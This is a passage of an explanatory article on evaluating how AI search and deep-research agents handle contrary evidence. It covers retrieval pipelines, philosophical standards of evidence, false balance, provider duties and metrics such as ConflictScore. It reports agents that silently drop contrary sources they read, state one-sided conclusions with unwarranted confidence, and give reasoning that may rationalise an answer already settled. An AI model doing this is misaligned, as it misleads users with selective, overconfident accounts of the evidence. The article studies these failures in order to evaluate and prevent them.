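# Evaluating whether AI systems use retrieved evidence responsibly

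## How AI systems find and use sources, and where contrary evidence can drop out

Many AI systems look for sources before they answer a question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for example, can search the web and return answers with links. The user can click on a link to check whether the page supports the sentence next to it, but can't tell from the links whether the system found evidence against its answer and left it out, or never looked for any.

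Contrary evidence, meaning sources that count against the answer a system gives or is likely to give, can drop out at several points between the question and the finished text. To judge whether a system uses evidence responsibly, an evaluator needs to know enough about how these systems work to find out where the evidence dropped out and whether there was a good reason for it.

### From a question to a cited answer

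The simplest design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program finds the passages in a collection that most resemble the question and puts them into the input of a language model, which writes the answer. The program searches only once, and the model has no influence over the search.

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* contrasts the fixed retrieval of RAG with this kind of search, which adapts to what it finds. A deep research agent is a search agent that produces a long report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, summarizes the usual procedure as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

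Planning here means breaking a question into smaller ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes parallel planning, where the sub-questions are independent, and sequential planning, where each step depends on the results of the previous one. Some systems also explore several branches and prune them. Sequential planning is more flexible, but the first few pages an agent reads can affect everything it looks for afterwards.

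### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a deep research agent whether an exercise programme prevents falls. Twenty equally good trials have tested the programme. Twelve count in favour of it and eight against. These twenty trials are the candidate pool, which *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of documents an evaluator fixes in advance for a question. A trial is surfaced when it appears in the agent's search results, and opened when the agent reads its full text.

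| Stage | Trials for | Trials against | Where an evaluator would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 12 | 8 | The evaluator's own list |
| Surfaced | 7 | 3 | Log of queries and results |
| Opened | 4 | 1 | Log of opened documents |
| Cited | 3 | 0 | The final text |

The agent then writes, without qualification, that the programme works, and accurately cites three trials. Someone who checked every link would find nothing wrong, even though eight of the twenty trials point the other way. Xiao and colleagues warn that a report can do well on citation support, factual correctness and usefulness even when the agent has assembled a one-sided set of evidence.

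The numbers need some care. The agent's search also missed five of the favourable trials, the same number as it missed on the other side, and the agent opened one favourable trial that it did not cite. No agent reads everything. The worrying part is how the balance drifts, from 12 against 8 to 3 against none, and with counts this small chance alone could produce a drift like that in a single run. (A real review would also combine the sizes of the effects instead of counting trials. Counts are just easier to follow through the stages.)

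### Where a contrary source can disappear

Contrary evidence can first drop out at the query. An agent that searches for proof that exercise prevents falls may get different pages from one that searches for trials with no effect. The difference may be smaller than expected, though. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched Google with an affirmative and a negative version of each of their questions, and many of the same pages came back for both. The source of a query also matters. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, traced more than half of the agents' queries to the models' own guesses rather than to anything they had retrieved. Evaluators can check this stage with a query log, if a complete one exists. OpenAI's web search tool for developers logs each search, and the log usually, but not always, includes the queries.

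Contrary evidence can also drop out when results are ranked. The agent in *Bridge Evidence* (2026) can search Wikipedia up to four times. For each query, the retriever returns 50 paragraphs, but only the top 10 go into the agent's context, the text the model has in front of it when it writes. If a contrary paragraph ranks eleventh, the retriever has found it but the agent can't use it. To detect this, an evaluator needs both the list of 50 retrieved paragraphs and the list of 10 that reached the agent.

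Next the agent chooses which results to open, often based on only a title and a line or two of text. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Toyota first came out, for which Google's snippets showed 1933, 1937 and 1955. These dates look contradictory, but the full articles were about different things, such as different divisions of the company and the release of its first cars. An agent that relies on snippets could miss a real conflict as easily as report a false one. It may also choose poor sources. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its research agent kept choosing content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over academic PDFs further down the list. Adding advice about source quality to the agent's instructions helped.

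A log of opened pages would show this kind of loss, and some developers provide one. OpenAI's tool records opening a page and searching within it as separate actions, and it can return a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. xAI's *Citations*, part of the documentation for its Grok models, describes a similar list of all the sources the agent encountered, including any it looked at and judged not relevant enough. These lists are useful, but an evaluator can't tell from an address alone whether the source supported or contradicted the answer, or why the agent dropped it.

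Even an opened page may reach the model only in part. Wan and colleagues prepared their data the way many RAG systems do. They cut each web page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), kept the window that best matched the question, and left out the address and publication date. If a trial report is processed this way, the model might receive the paragraph about the programme's aims but not the one with the disappointing result. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can otherwise take in more. In Anthropic's system, the loss could happen between agents. Several subagents search at the same time and summarise what they find for a lead agent, which writes the answer. A subagent might open a contrary trial but leave it out of its summary, so the trial would be logged as opened although the lead agent never received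 it. To detect this, an evaluator needs the text that passed from one model to the next.

Xiao and colleagues describe how an agent can stop searching before it finds contrary evidence. An early document in favour of a claim leads the agent to run similar queries and open more documents in favour, and it stops before it reaches any against. The log records when the search ended but not what further queries would have found, so the evaluator has to know the candidate pool or run the search again with a different stopping rule.

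How a model treats a source after reading it is harder to observe. The model may discount the source, giving it little or no weight, and logs don't record this. *DiagChain* (2026), a test for agents that reconstruct the steps of a cyberattack, measures the outcome. Its attribution gap rate is the share of the relevant evidence an agent observed that is missing from its final citations. If all five trials opened in the falls example count as relevant, the agent's rate is 40%, because it left out two of them, one on each side. The measure separates failure to find evidence from failure to use it, but a high rate doesn't show whether the agent had good reason to leave evidence out.

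A system may add citations only after it has written the report. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent receives the finished report and the documents and identifies where the citations should go. This can produce accurate links, but they are weak evidence of which sources the model relied on to reach its conclusion.

### Four cases that look the same

Of the eight contrary trials, five never came up in the search. Two came up but the agent didn't open them, and it opened only one. The agent may have read that trial and rejected it for a reason, for instance because the participants seemed too unlike the people the user had in mind. Whether or not the reason was good, the agent could have told the user what it was. It may instead have read the trial and ignored it, so that the result did not affect the answer.

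A contrary source can drop out of an agent's final answer in four ways: the agent never found it, found it but didn't open it, read it and rejected it for a reason, or read it and ignored it. The answer looks the same in each case. Xiao and Yu (2026) make most of these distinctions in the experiments reported in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. When an agent starts from a wrong hypothesis and ends with a wrong answer, they check whether it failed to retrieve the opposing evidence, retrieved it but didn't open it, or opened it and still answered wrongly. They count a document as read only if the agent opened the full text rather than just seeing a snippet.

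These two failures need different fixes. Better queries might help an agent that never finds contrary trials, but they won't help one that reads such trials and ignores them. Developers can't always tell which problem they have. When users of Anthropic's system complained that agents were missing obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or a failing tool until they added full tracing of the agents' steps.

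With good logs, an evaluator can separate a source that the agent never found from one that it found but didn't open. It is harder to tell whether the agent rejected a source or ignored it, because in both cases the logs show a page that the agent opened and did not cite. The model's written reasoning may include the reason, if the developer keeps that text and it reflects what drove the answer. Otherwise, the evaluator probably needs to run an experiment. For example, if the agent may have rejected a trial because its participants were unsuitable, the evaluator could edit the report to describe suitable participants and run the task again. If the agent had rejected the trial for that reason, the trial should now affect the answer, and if the agent was ignoring it, the answer probably won't change. Reversing the trial's result instead would not be enough, because a trial with unsuitable participants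 should count for little whatever its result.

### Earlier experiments on conflicting documents

Researchers were studying how models handle contrary documents before search agents were common, and they began with a narrower question: if a document contradicts what a model learned in training, which of the two does the model follow? Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, named the two sides parametric knowledge (what training has stored in the model) and contextual knowledge (what is in the passage that comes with the question). They set one against the other by swapping names. In their example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now had Taiwan in place of Germany, and the model, asked whom the US fought in the First World War, still answered Germany. They used only questions that the model had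 got right with the original passage, and they summed up the results in a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that gave the original name and $p_s$ the share that gave the substitute. In one set-up the shares were 17% and 47%, for a ratio of 27%; the remaining answers gave neither name. Models trained on a set of news questions gave the original name up to 75% of the time, and the ratio rose with model size.

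Later work attributed much of this to the experimental set-up. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave a model 100 passages where Longpre's team had given it one. With the name swapped in all of them, the ratio dropped to 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models might resist swapped text because it can be incoherent, as when a passage makes London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting an answer that contradicted what the model remembered, whether or not the memory was correct, and models that saw only this passage readily accepted it. But when both teams gave models documents that disagreed with each other, which is much closer to the falls question,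 the models tended to choose the answer that matched what they had learned in training. Chen and colleagues also found that the disagreement hardly lowered the model's confidence.

Wan and colleagues tested models using text from real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph supporting yes and one supporting no, in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model gave the answer it supported, across pairings with at least five opposing paragraphs. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone neutral had little effect or lowered it slightly. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are far behind current ones, so the results are better read as a list of things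 to check than as a description of today's systems.

In all of these experiments, the model could not choose what to read, so it could misjudge a passage but could not fail to search for one or leave one unopened. The experiments also mostly did not address how a model should answer a disputed question. In 2025, Cattan and colleagues sorted conflicts between sources into types and set a standard for answering each. If pages disagree because some are out of date, the answer should use the newer information, and if research findings conflict, it should describe the disagreement neutrally.

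## What responsible use of evidence requires, and who answers for it

The agent in the falls example cited three trials accurately and left out all the opposing evidence. Most people would say it handled the evidence badly, but it is harder to say which rule it broke. Philosophers have proposed several possible rules and disagree about which of the eight missing trials count against the agent.

### Evidence someone has, and evidence they should have had

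Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), held that anyone who applies inductive logic to a real question must use all the evidence they have. He called this the requirement of total evidence. Carl Hempel, in *Inductive Inconsistencies* (1960), explained that it matters because two arguments with true premises can make opposite conclusions look very probable. Someone who reasons only from the twelve favourable trials can conclude that the exercise programme almost certainly works, and someone who reasons only from the eight contrary trials can conclude that it almost certainly doesn't. Both go wrong by leaving out evidence, even though the facts they use are true.

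Carnap's requirement applies only to evidence that the reasoner already has. The agent opened one contrary trial, so it had to take that one into account, but the requirement does not cover the other seven, which it did not open. An agent could therefore satisfy the requirement by searching very little.

Sanford Goldberg, in *Should Have Known* (2017), fills this gap with social expectations. A doctor who hasn't read about a drug's newly discovered side effects has no evidence of them, but patients are entitled to expect doctors to keep up, so the ignorance is no excuse. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, objects that this lets bad social norms decide what counts as good reasoning. On Goldberg's view, if a profession doesn't expect its members to read trials from poorer countries, they do nothing wrong by ignoring them. Similarly, if users of AI search get used to sloppy answers and stop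 expecting better, a standard based on their expectations drops too.

Simion bases the standard on function instead. In *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe*, Simion describes a detective who finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and his written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that the butler, a close friend, did it. Simion argues that people have a duty to believe something when they have sufficient and undefeated evidence for it. A person's way of forming beliefs is malfunctioning if it doesn't produce a belief for which such evidence is easily available. Simion compares this to lungs, which are not working properly if they take in no oxygen in a room full of it, whereas a heart can work properly while pumping orange juice.

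The paper defines evidence in terms of probability. A fact $e$ is evidence for a claim $p$ if the person is in a position to know $e$ and

$$P(p \mid e) > P(p)$$

where $P$ is the probability given everything else the person has to go on. A further fact $d$, which the person is also in a position to know, is a defeater if it lowers the probability again:

$$P(p \mid e \,\&\, d) < P(p \mid e)$$

To illustrate with invented numbers for the falls question, suppose a trial comes out in favour 60% of the time if the programme works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, and the agent starts out 50% confident that it works. Each favourable trial then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each contrary trial divides them by 1.5. The four favourable trials that the agent opened raise the probability to about 84%, and the contrary one lowers it to about 77%. The contrary trial is a defeater even though the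 programme still probably works. The agent didn't have to change its answer, but it should have been less sure.

Simion sets three limits on what counts as easily available evidence: whether a person can process that kind of evidence, how much they can take in at once, and whether it is at hand in their surroundings. People ought to read the newspaper on the table in front of them, but this duty doesn't extend to a letter under the doormat. Simion also distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to come to know it, which takes a further step such as going into the next room. Simion takes no position on whether people have a duty to take such steps.

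Opening a search result looks like a further step of this kind. So an agent that opens a contrary trial and ignores it is malfunctioning by Simion's standard, but it is unclear whether the standard covers the two trials it found but didn't open, or the five it never found. Simion also says that when there is too much to take in, people should take up whatever is most easily available. For a search agent that probably means the top results, so an agent could meet the standard by reading only those, even if the ranking was one-sided.

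Virtue accounts judge the inquirer's character and habits more than any single belief. *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* (Buckley, 2025) lists some marks of a good believer: a good-faith effort to avoid bias, careful attention to evidence, skill at reasoning, and a willingness to reflect on beliefs and give reasons for them. Such a person would look for trials that found no effect before answering, without being asked. This standard seems closer to what users want from a research tool, and it covers searching for evidence as well as reading it. But habits show only over many cases, so a single run of the falls question can't reveal them.

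### Right answers from bad searches, and the reverse

If the programme really does prevent falls, the agent gave the right answer and would get full marks on a test that grades only final answers. Even an agent's confidence can be right by luck. With the numbers above, all twenty trials together support a probability of about 84%, because the eight contrary trials cancel out eight of the favourable ones and leave four. An agent that read only four favourable trials would also arrive at 84%. But if eight trials had been favourable and twelve contrary, the same agent could have read the same four trials and given the same answer, when the evidence as a whole supported only 16%.

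Suppose the programme doesn't work, and several trials that found no effect were never published. An agent could search for both kinds of result, open all twenty published trials, weigh them fairly and report that the programme probably works. Its conclusion would be wrong because of the unpublished trials, not because it had searched badly.

Buckley describes two people in roughly these positions. Stubborn Sam has plenty of evidence that humans are changing the climate, but he doesn't look at it carefully and still denies that they are. Diligent Doug lives in a community whose leaders have cut off outside evidence on the subject. He often researches it at the library, but the evidence he can get leads him to the same false conclusion as Sam. Buckley doesn't think Doug deserves blame, but is open to the idea that Sam does.

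Whole test scores can mislead in the same way. An agent that looks only for supporting evidence will seem reliable on questions where the first answer that comes up is usually right, and a careful agent will keep making mistakes in a field that mainly publishes its successes. To judge whether an agent uses evidence responsibly, an evaluator therefore has to examine how it searched and what it did with the results, as well as how often it was right.

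### Good grounds for discounting a source

These standards all allow an agent to treat sources differently. There are at least five good reasons to give a source little or no weight, but all five are easy to misuse.

| Ground | How it could apply to a contrary trial | How an agent could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor method | Most participants dropped out | It counts a favourable trial with the same problem in full |
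| Duplication | Two papers report the same trial | It drops both papers when it should count the trial once |
| Out of date | The trial tested an older version of the programme | It rejects the trial for its age, though nothing relevant has changed |
| Irrelevance | The participants were young athletes, and the user asked about people over 80 | It reads the question more narrowly than the user meant it |
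| Conflict of interest | A company that sells a rival programme paid for the trial | It treats the funding as proof that the result is false |

A useful check is whether the agent would have discounted the trial for the same reason if the result had been favourable. This check matters most for duplicates, which are hard to notice when they agree with the answer. In the numerical example, counting one of the four favourable trials twice would raise the probability from 77% back to 84%, completely cancelling the effect of the contrary trial. Of the reasons for discounting a trial, conflict of interest is probably the easiest to abuse. A trial's funding is a reason to look harder at its methods, and perhaps to give it less weight, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

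A report that explained every page the agent skipped would be unreadable, so the agent needs a rule about what to disclose. A reasonable one is to mention a discounted source if counting it in full would change the answer or noticeably change how sure the reader should be. Contestable reasons also need more disclosure than obvious ones. The agent doesn't need to report ignoring a second copy of the same paper, but a reader might well disagree about how much a trial's funding matters. In the falls example, it would be enough to say that one trial found no effect but most of its participants dropped out. An agent can't list trials it never found, but it can say where it searched and when it stopped.

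Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for more than this in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written at Google DeepMind and Google Research. In their framework, users could ask an agent how it weighted conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. But they warn that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible explanation for an answer already settled, so an evaluator would still have to test the reasons an agent gives.

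### The false-balance objection

Asking agents to report contrary evidence can also mislead people. Suppose nineteen good trials show that the programme works and one small, badly run trial shows that it doesn't. An answer with a paragraph for each side could be accurate in every sentence and still leave the reader thinking that researchers are divided. Adding that the small trial was weak may not help much, because someone skimming two paragraphs of the same length may miss the qualification. On topics like vaccines, there is always someone to cite on the other side, so an agent that had to give both sides equal space would repeatedly mislead people in the same direction.

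This seems right, and Simion's account helps to explain why. In another of the paper's cases, an anxious woman hears reliable experts say that vaccines are safe but suspends judgement because scientists sometimes get things wrong. Simion counts this as resistance to evidence too. By the same standard, an agent that calls the evidence mixed when it clearly points one way has failed to take up evidence, however fair it sounds. For Marchal and colleagues, an agent's competence also includes the ability to recognise a firm scientific consensus despite loud disagreement at the fringes, and to explain why a debate exists where there is one.

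Giving a source little weight is different from leaving it out. The answer can discuss mostly the nineteen trials and use half a sentence to explain why the other one counts for so little. The reader still comes away with the same conclusion and can check the reason. The disclosure rule above already allows an agent to leave out a page that would make no difference to the answer.

But an agent already leaning towards an answer could misuse this reply by calling every contrary source weak and describing the result as weighting by quality. The reply works only if the agent judges quality by features that don't depend on what a source concludes, such as the number of participants or how many dropped out. The objection also doesn't defend the agent in the original falls example, where all twenty trials were equally good.

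### Whether these standards fit a machine

Philosophers wrote most of these standards for people, who have beliefs and can feel ashamed of missing something obvious. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models are not epistemic agents, meaning they don't form beliefs or judge evidence. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links carry probabilities learned from human text. Each answer is one path through the graph, and a conclusion is just where the path ends. In their view, adding retrieval makes the system more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

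If they are right, there is a good case for assessing only reliability. It would be a mistake to ask whether the agent rejected the contrary trial for a reason or ignored it, because nothing in the machine corresponds to having a reason. An evaluator could measure how often the answers are right, as with a thermometer, and leave it at that. (Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't go this far themselves. They want evaluation to go beyond whether a model's output looks like a human's.)

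Assessing reliability alone is not enough, because it requires someone to know the right answers. Nobody knows them yet for disputed questions, where contrary evidence matters most. An evaluator can still check whether the agent searched for both kinds of trial, opened them and reported what it found. None of these checks depends on the agent having beliefs. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that if agents come to know more than people do in some fields, evaluators won't be able to judge the output and will have to judge the process, for instance whether the reasoning is consistent and testable.

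So it may be possible to assess an agent's conduct without blaming it. Buckley argues that people do this with each other. Doug deserves no blame, but his neighbours can still hold him to account by no longer taking his word on climate change. Buckley borrows a comparison with a driver who had good reason to think he was sober. Nobody should resent him, but he still has to pay the fine. A hospital could treat a search agent similarly. If the hospital finds that the agent skips contrary trials, it can stop using the agent for questions about treatment without first settling whether a machine can be at fault.

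But Buckley's argument is about persons. It assumes that a belief belongs to the believer in a way that an itch doesn't, and a critic could say that nothing belongs to a search agent in that way. Simion's approach avoids this problem, because lungs can malfunction without being responsible for anything. Simion and Kelp have already applied the idea to AI. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) summarises their view as being that an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function.

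The functional view depends on what a search agent's function is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that developers optimise for helpfulness, efficiency and profit as well as truthfulness. If the function of a language model is to produce text that people like, then a model that ignores a contrary trial may be working perfectly. A product that a company sells as a research assistant is different, because the company has given it the job of finding out what the evidence shows. This seems like the best version of the functional view, but it makes the standard depend partly on what the company promises.

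Two of the 2026 frameworks judge systems by what they do and avoid the question of machine beliefs. Marchal and colleagues ask for competence, which includes judging how reliable evidence is; falsifiability, which means presenting claims so that others can check them and prove them wrong; and virtuous behaviour, such as honesty about the limits of the agent's knowledge and a readiness to revise conclusions. They say today's agents do not seek the truth in this sense, because the agents do not take the initiative to look for evidence against their own conclusions. They also note that evaluations still mostly check whether claims trace back to sources and whether the citations are correct.

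Karnatak and colleagues ask whether a particular person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They set three conditions, none of which can make up for the lack of another. The system has to make its limits clear when it matters (humility), let the user inspect and contest the basis of an answer (access), and treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. Access requires that the user can match claims to evidence, see why the system selected its sources, and challenge the result. The falls answer does well on the first of these, since every link supports its sentence, but fails on the second, because the user can't see that the agent opened a contrary trial and dropped it. It also fails on humility, even if the programme works, because it states the conclusion without qualification. The framework is a set of principles without a scoring method, so someone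 else would have to decide how much access is enough.

### Who answers for what the system left out

When an agent uses evidence badly, someone may have to answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the machine can't, and that this affects whether anyone should believe what it produces. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as an action. A person who says that the house is on fire commits to defending the claim and acting on it, for instance by leaving. A two-year-old who says the same words without understanding that they are a reason to run away hasn't really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that because machines can't take responsibility for their actions, they can't assert anything, and so can't give testimony.

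Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to the squawks in Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, and nobody can ask it to defend its view. Sparrow and Flenady think an AI's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. Usually someone already has, so people don't notice that the outputs depend on it. The person who vouches doesn't need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable.

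Citations close only part of the gap. Each link leads to a trial whose authors stand behind its results, but none of them has claimed that these three trials fairly represent the research, which is what the user most needs to know. Even when a system's citations are perfect, there may be no person who vouches for its selection of trials.

Not everyone will accept Brandom's theory of assertion, and Sparrow and Flenady themselves mention a book in which Cappelen and Dever credit AI outputs with meaning. But the practical point doesn't depend on the theory. When an answer turns out to be one-sided, "the machine said so" may explain why a doctor repeated it, but it doesn't justify what the doctor told the patient. Sparrow and Flenady also see the opposite danger, that institutions will hold people responsible for outputs they couldn't check. A doctor who had checked all three links in the falls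 answer would be in that position.

That is a reason to put the duty on the provider. Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They think subtle errors do more harm than obvious inventions, because subtle errors convince experts too and the damage to shared knowledge builds up slowly. The one-sided answer about falls fits this description well. They also attribute small mistruths, oversimplifications and bias towards one school of thought to the provider's design choices. In the systems described earlier, the developers, not the users, decided how many results reached the model and whether its instructions mentioned source quality. In 2024, Microsoft told Bing users in a notice to check the facts before acting on an answer, but users can't easily check facts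 that the answer leaves out.

Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those they found mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They consider the most promising precedent to be a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech, which would include designing systems to use a range of sources that represent the field.

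The strongest argument for this proposal is that the provider is often the only party that can fix the problem. But a provider can't read every answer, so a fair duty would have to apply to the system's general behavior and not to each mistake. A provider could also easily show plurality by adding a fringe source to every answer, which brings back false balance. Requiring the sources to be representative helps, but then someone has to decide which sources are representative for each question.

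The provider need not carry all the responsibility. Karnatak and colleagues mention an account by Tanchuk and Taylor that divides it among individuals, tools, institutions and their surroundings. One sensible way to divide it is by who could have prevented the loss. If the contrary trials ranked too low to reach the model, the company that runs the search could have prevented it. If a hospital built its own agent and told it to find support for the programme, the hospital could have prevented it. A doctor who knows that an agent tends to miss contrary evidence, and passes on its answer without a warning, has vouched for an answer they had reason to doubt.

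### What developers say their models should do

Some providers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, which gives users a standard to hold them to. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's main document of this kind, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does would plausibly include telling the user that it had read a contrary trial and set it aside. An earlier version of the document grouped some principles under the heading "Seek the truth together". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found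 them similar in philosophy and in practice. Conflicting evidence is often a hard case, and his main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic is more specific about balance on political questions. It wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on them, and to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic. It says a model can fail to respect a user's independence by, for example, refusing to engage with some arguments. Asking for both balance and accuracy roughly answers the false-balance objection, though the company doesn't say here how a model should choose when the two conflict.

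Anthropic's broader document is a constitution for Claude. An outside summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, says it asks Claude to be truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice". Calibrated means sounding only as sure as the evidence allows, and the falls answer sounded surer than that. The January 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly gives the model factors to weigh and sets few absolute rules. This makes sense for conflicting evidence, because no rule about how many contrary sources to cite would suit every question, but it also makes violations harder to prove.

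Anthropic's constitution plays a large part in training Claude, but the version online in late November 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, says that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. So the constitution doesn't amount to vouching for any particular answer in Sparrow and Flenady's sense. But a user who finds that Claude has left out contrary trials can ask Anthropic whether its own tests showed the same problem.

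## Experiments that give a model conflicting documents

To test how a model handles contrary evidence, an evaluator can choose a question and a fixed set of documents that disagree about it, put them all into the model's input, and check whether the answer acknowledges the disagreement. Because the model doesn't search for documents, the evaluator knows that it received any contrary trial its answer omits.

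Newer experiments, unlike earlier ones, test whether the answer properly handles the disagreement between the documents, which requires first defining a proper answer.

### Different conflicts need different answers

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions and ran each through Google, keeping about nine results per question. Two annotators with linguistic training read the results and assigned any conflict to one of several types, each calling for a different answer. A third annotator reviewed the decision.

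| Kind of conflict | Questions | Expected answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | A direct answer, with no added doubt | When the Titanic set sail |
| Complementary information | 115 | The partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate | Who has the biggest airport (by area or by passengers) |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the disagreement | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes |
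| Outdated information | 62 | The newest figure, with older ones optional | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage |
| Misinformation | 5 | The correct answer, ignoring the unreliable source | When a television season came out |

The falls question belongs in the third row, but a model that treated every question that way would do badly on this test. For example, one search result about the Titanic gives the date the ship anchored in Ireland, a day after it left Southampton. An answer that presented the two dates as a dispute would confuse people.

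A language model graded whether each answer was of the expected kind, and its grades matched human graders' on 89 of 100 answers. With a plain prompt, models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the expected kind of answer 59% to 68% of the time. But the search results supported over 90% of the factual sentences in their answers, and when a question had one correct answer, the models included it about 90% of the time.

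The worst results were on conflicting opinions and research. Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, the best model overall, gave the expected answer to only 36% of these questions. When it failed, it usually presented a single view, or several with a strong lean towards one. Its score rose to 88% when the researchers told it the kind of conflict, and to 73% when it had to identify the kind itself before answering. So the model could describe a disagreement neutrally but often didn't do so by default. Having to identify the kind of conflict first slightly lowered its score on questions with no conflict, from 78% to 75%.

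*From Facts to Conclusions* (Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues, December 2025) turned these categories into a broader score, the Conflict-Aware Trust Score (CATS). CATS measures whether the model declines to answer only when the documents contain no answer, whether its claims are correct, whether its citations support them, and whether the answer suits the kind of conflict. Cattan and colleagues let a model drop outdated or false sources without mentioning them, but Jain and colleagues expect the answer to say when some sources are out of date and to explain briefly why a false claim is wrong.

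CATS has been used to measure the effect of training two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on worked examples in which the answer follows an assessment of each document and an explanation of the conflict. The share of answers that suited the conflict rose from 63% to 74% for Mistral and from 7% to 72% for Qwen. The test set had only 54 questions, so Mistral's improvement comes to six answers. Before training, Qwen had abstained on 41 of the 54, although only eight questions called for abstaining, so much of its gain came from abstaining less. Neither model became clearly better at naming the kind of conflict, with Mistral going from 43% to 44% and Qwen dropping from 42% to 37%. The models seem to have learned more about what a good answer looks like than about how to recognise a disagreement.

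### ConflictScore, claim by claim

A single grade for a whole answer doesn't show which sentences ignored the contrary evidence. In June 2026, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, introduced a measure that does. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a minimal factual statement.
2. It compares every claim with every document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
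3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document. The second, CS-R, takes the proportion of contradicting documents for each claim and averages it over all $n$ claims:

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

Here $|D_i^+|$ is the number of documents that support claim $i$ and $|D_i^-|$ is the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both scores. If every document contradicts a claim, CS-C doesn't count the claim, because the documents agree with each other, but CS-R gives it the worst possible value of 1.

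In the second step, a document counts as supporting a claim even if it backs only part of it. Liu and colleagues give the example of whether everyone should get vaccinated. Some documents recommend vaccination, and others describe exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. An unqualified yes conflicts with the second group, but both groups support a claim that mentions the exceptions.

In the falls example, the agent opened four favourable trials and one contrary trial. The scores depend on what the answer says and on which trials the evaluator includes:

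| Answer | Trials included | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The programme prevents falls." | The 5 opened (4 for, 1 against) | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Most trials found fewer falls, but one found no effect." | The 5 opened | 0 | 0 |
| "The programme prevents falls." | 4 for, with the contrary trial never opened | 0 | 0 |
| "The programme prevents falls." | All 20 in the pool (12 for, 8 against) | 1 | 0.4 |

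The flat claim in the first row is supported by some trials and contradicted by others, so CS-C is 1. Only one of the five trials contradicts it, so CS-R is 1/5. Older measures such as FActScore treat all the documents as one body of text and count a claim as correct if any document supports it, so they would give this answer full marks. In the second row, all five trials support part of the hedged claim and none contradicts it. The third row has the same flat answer as the first, but it gets a perfect score because the agent never opened the contrary trial.

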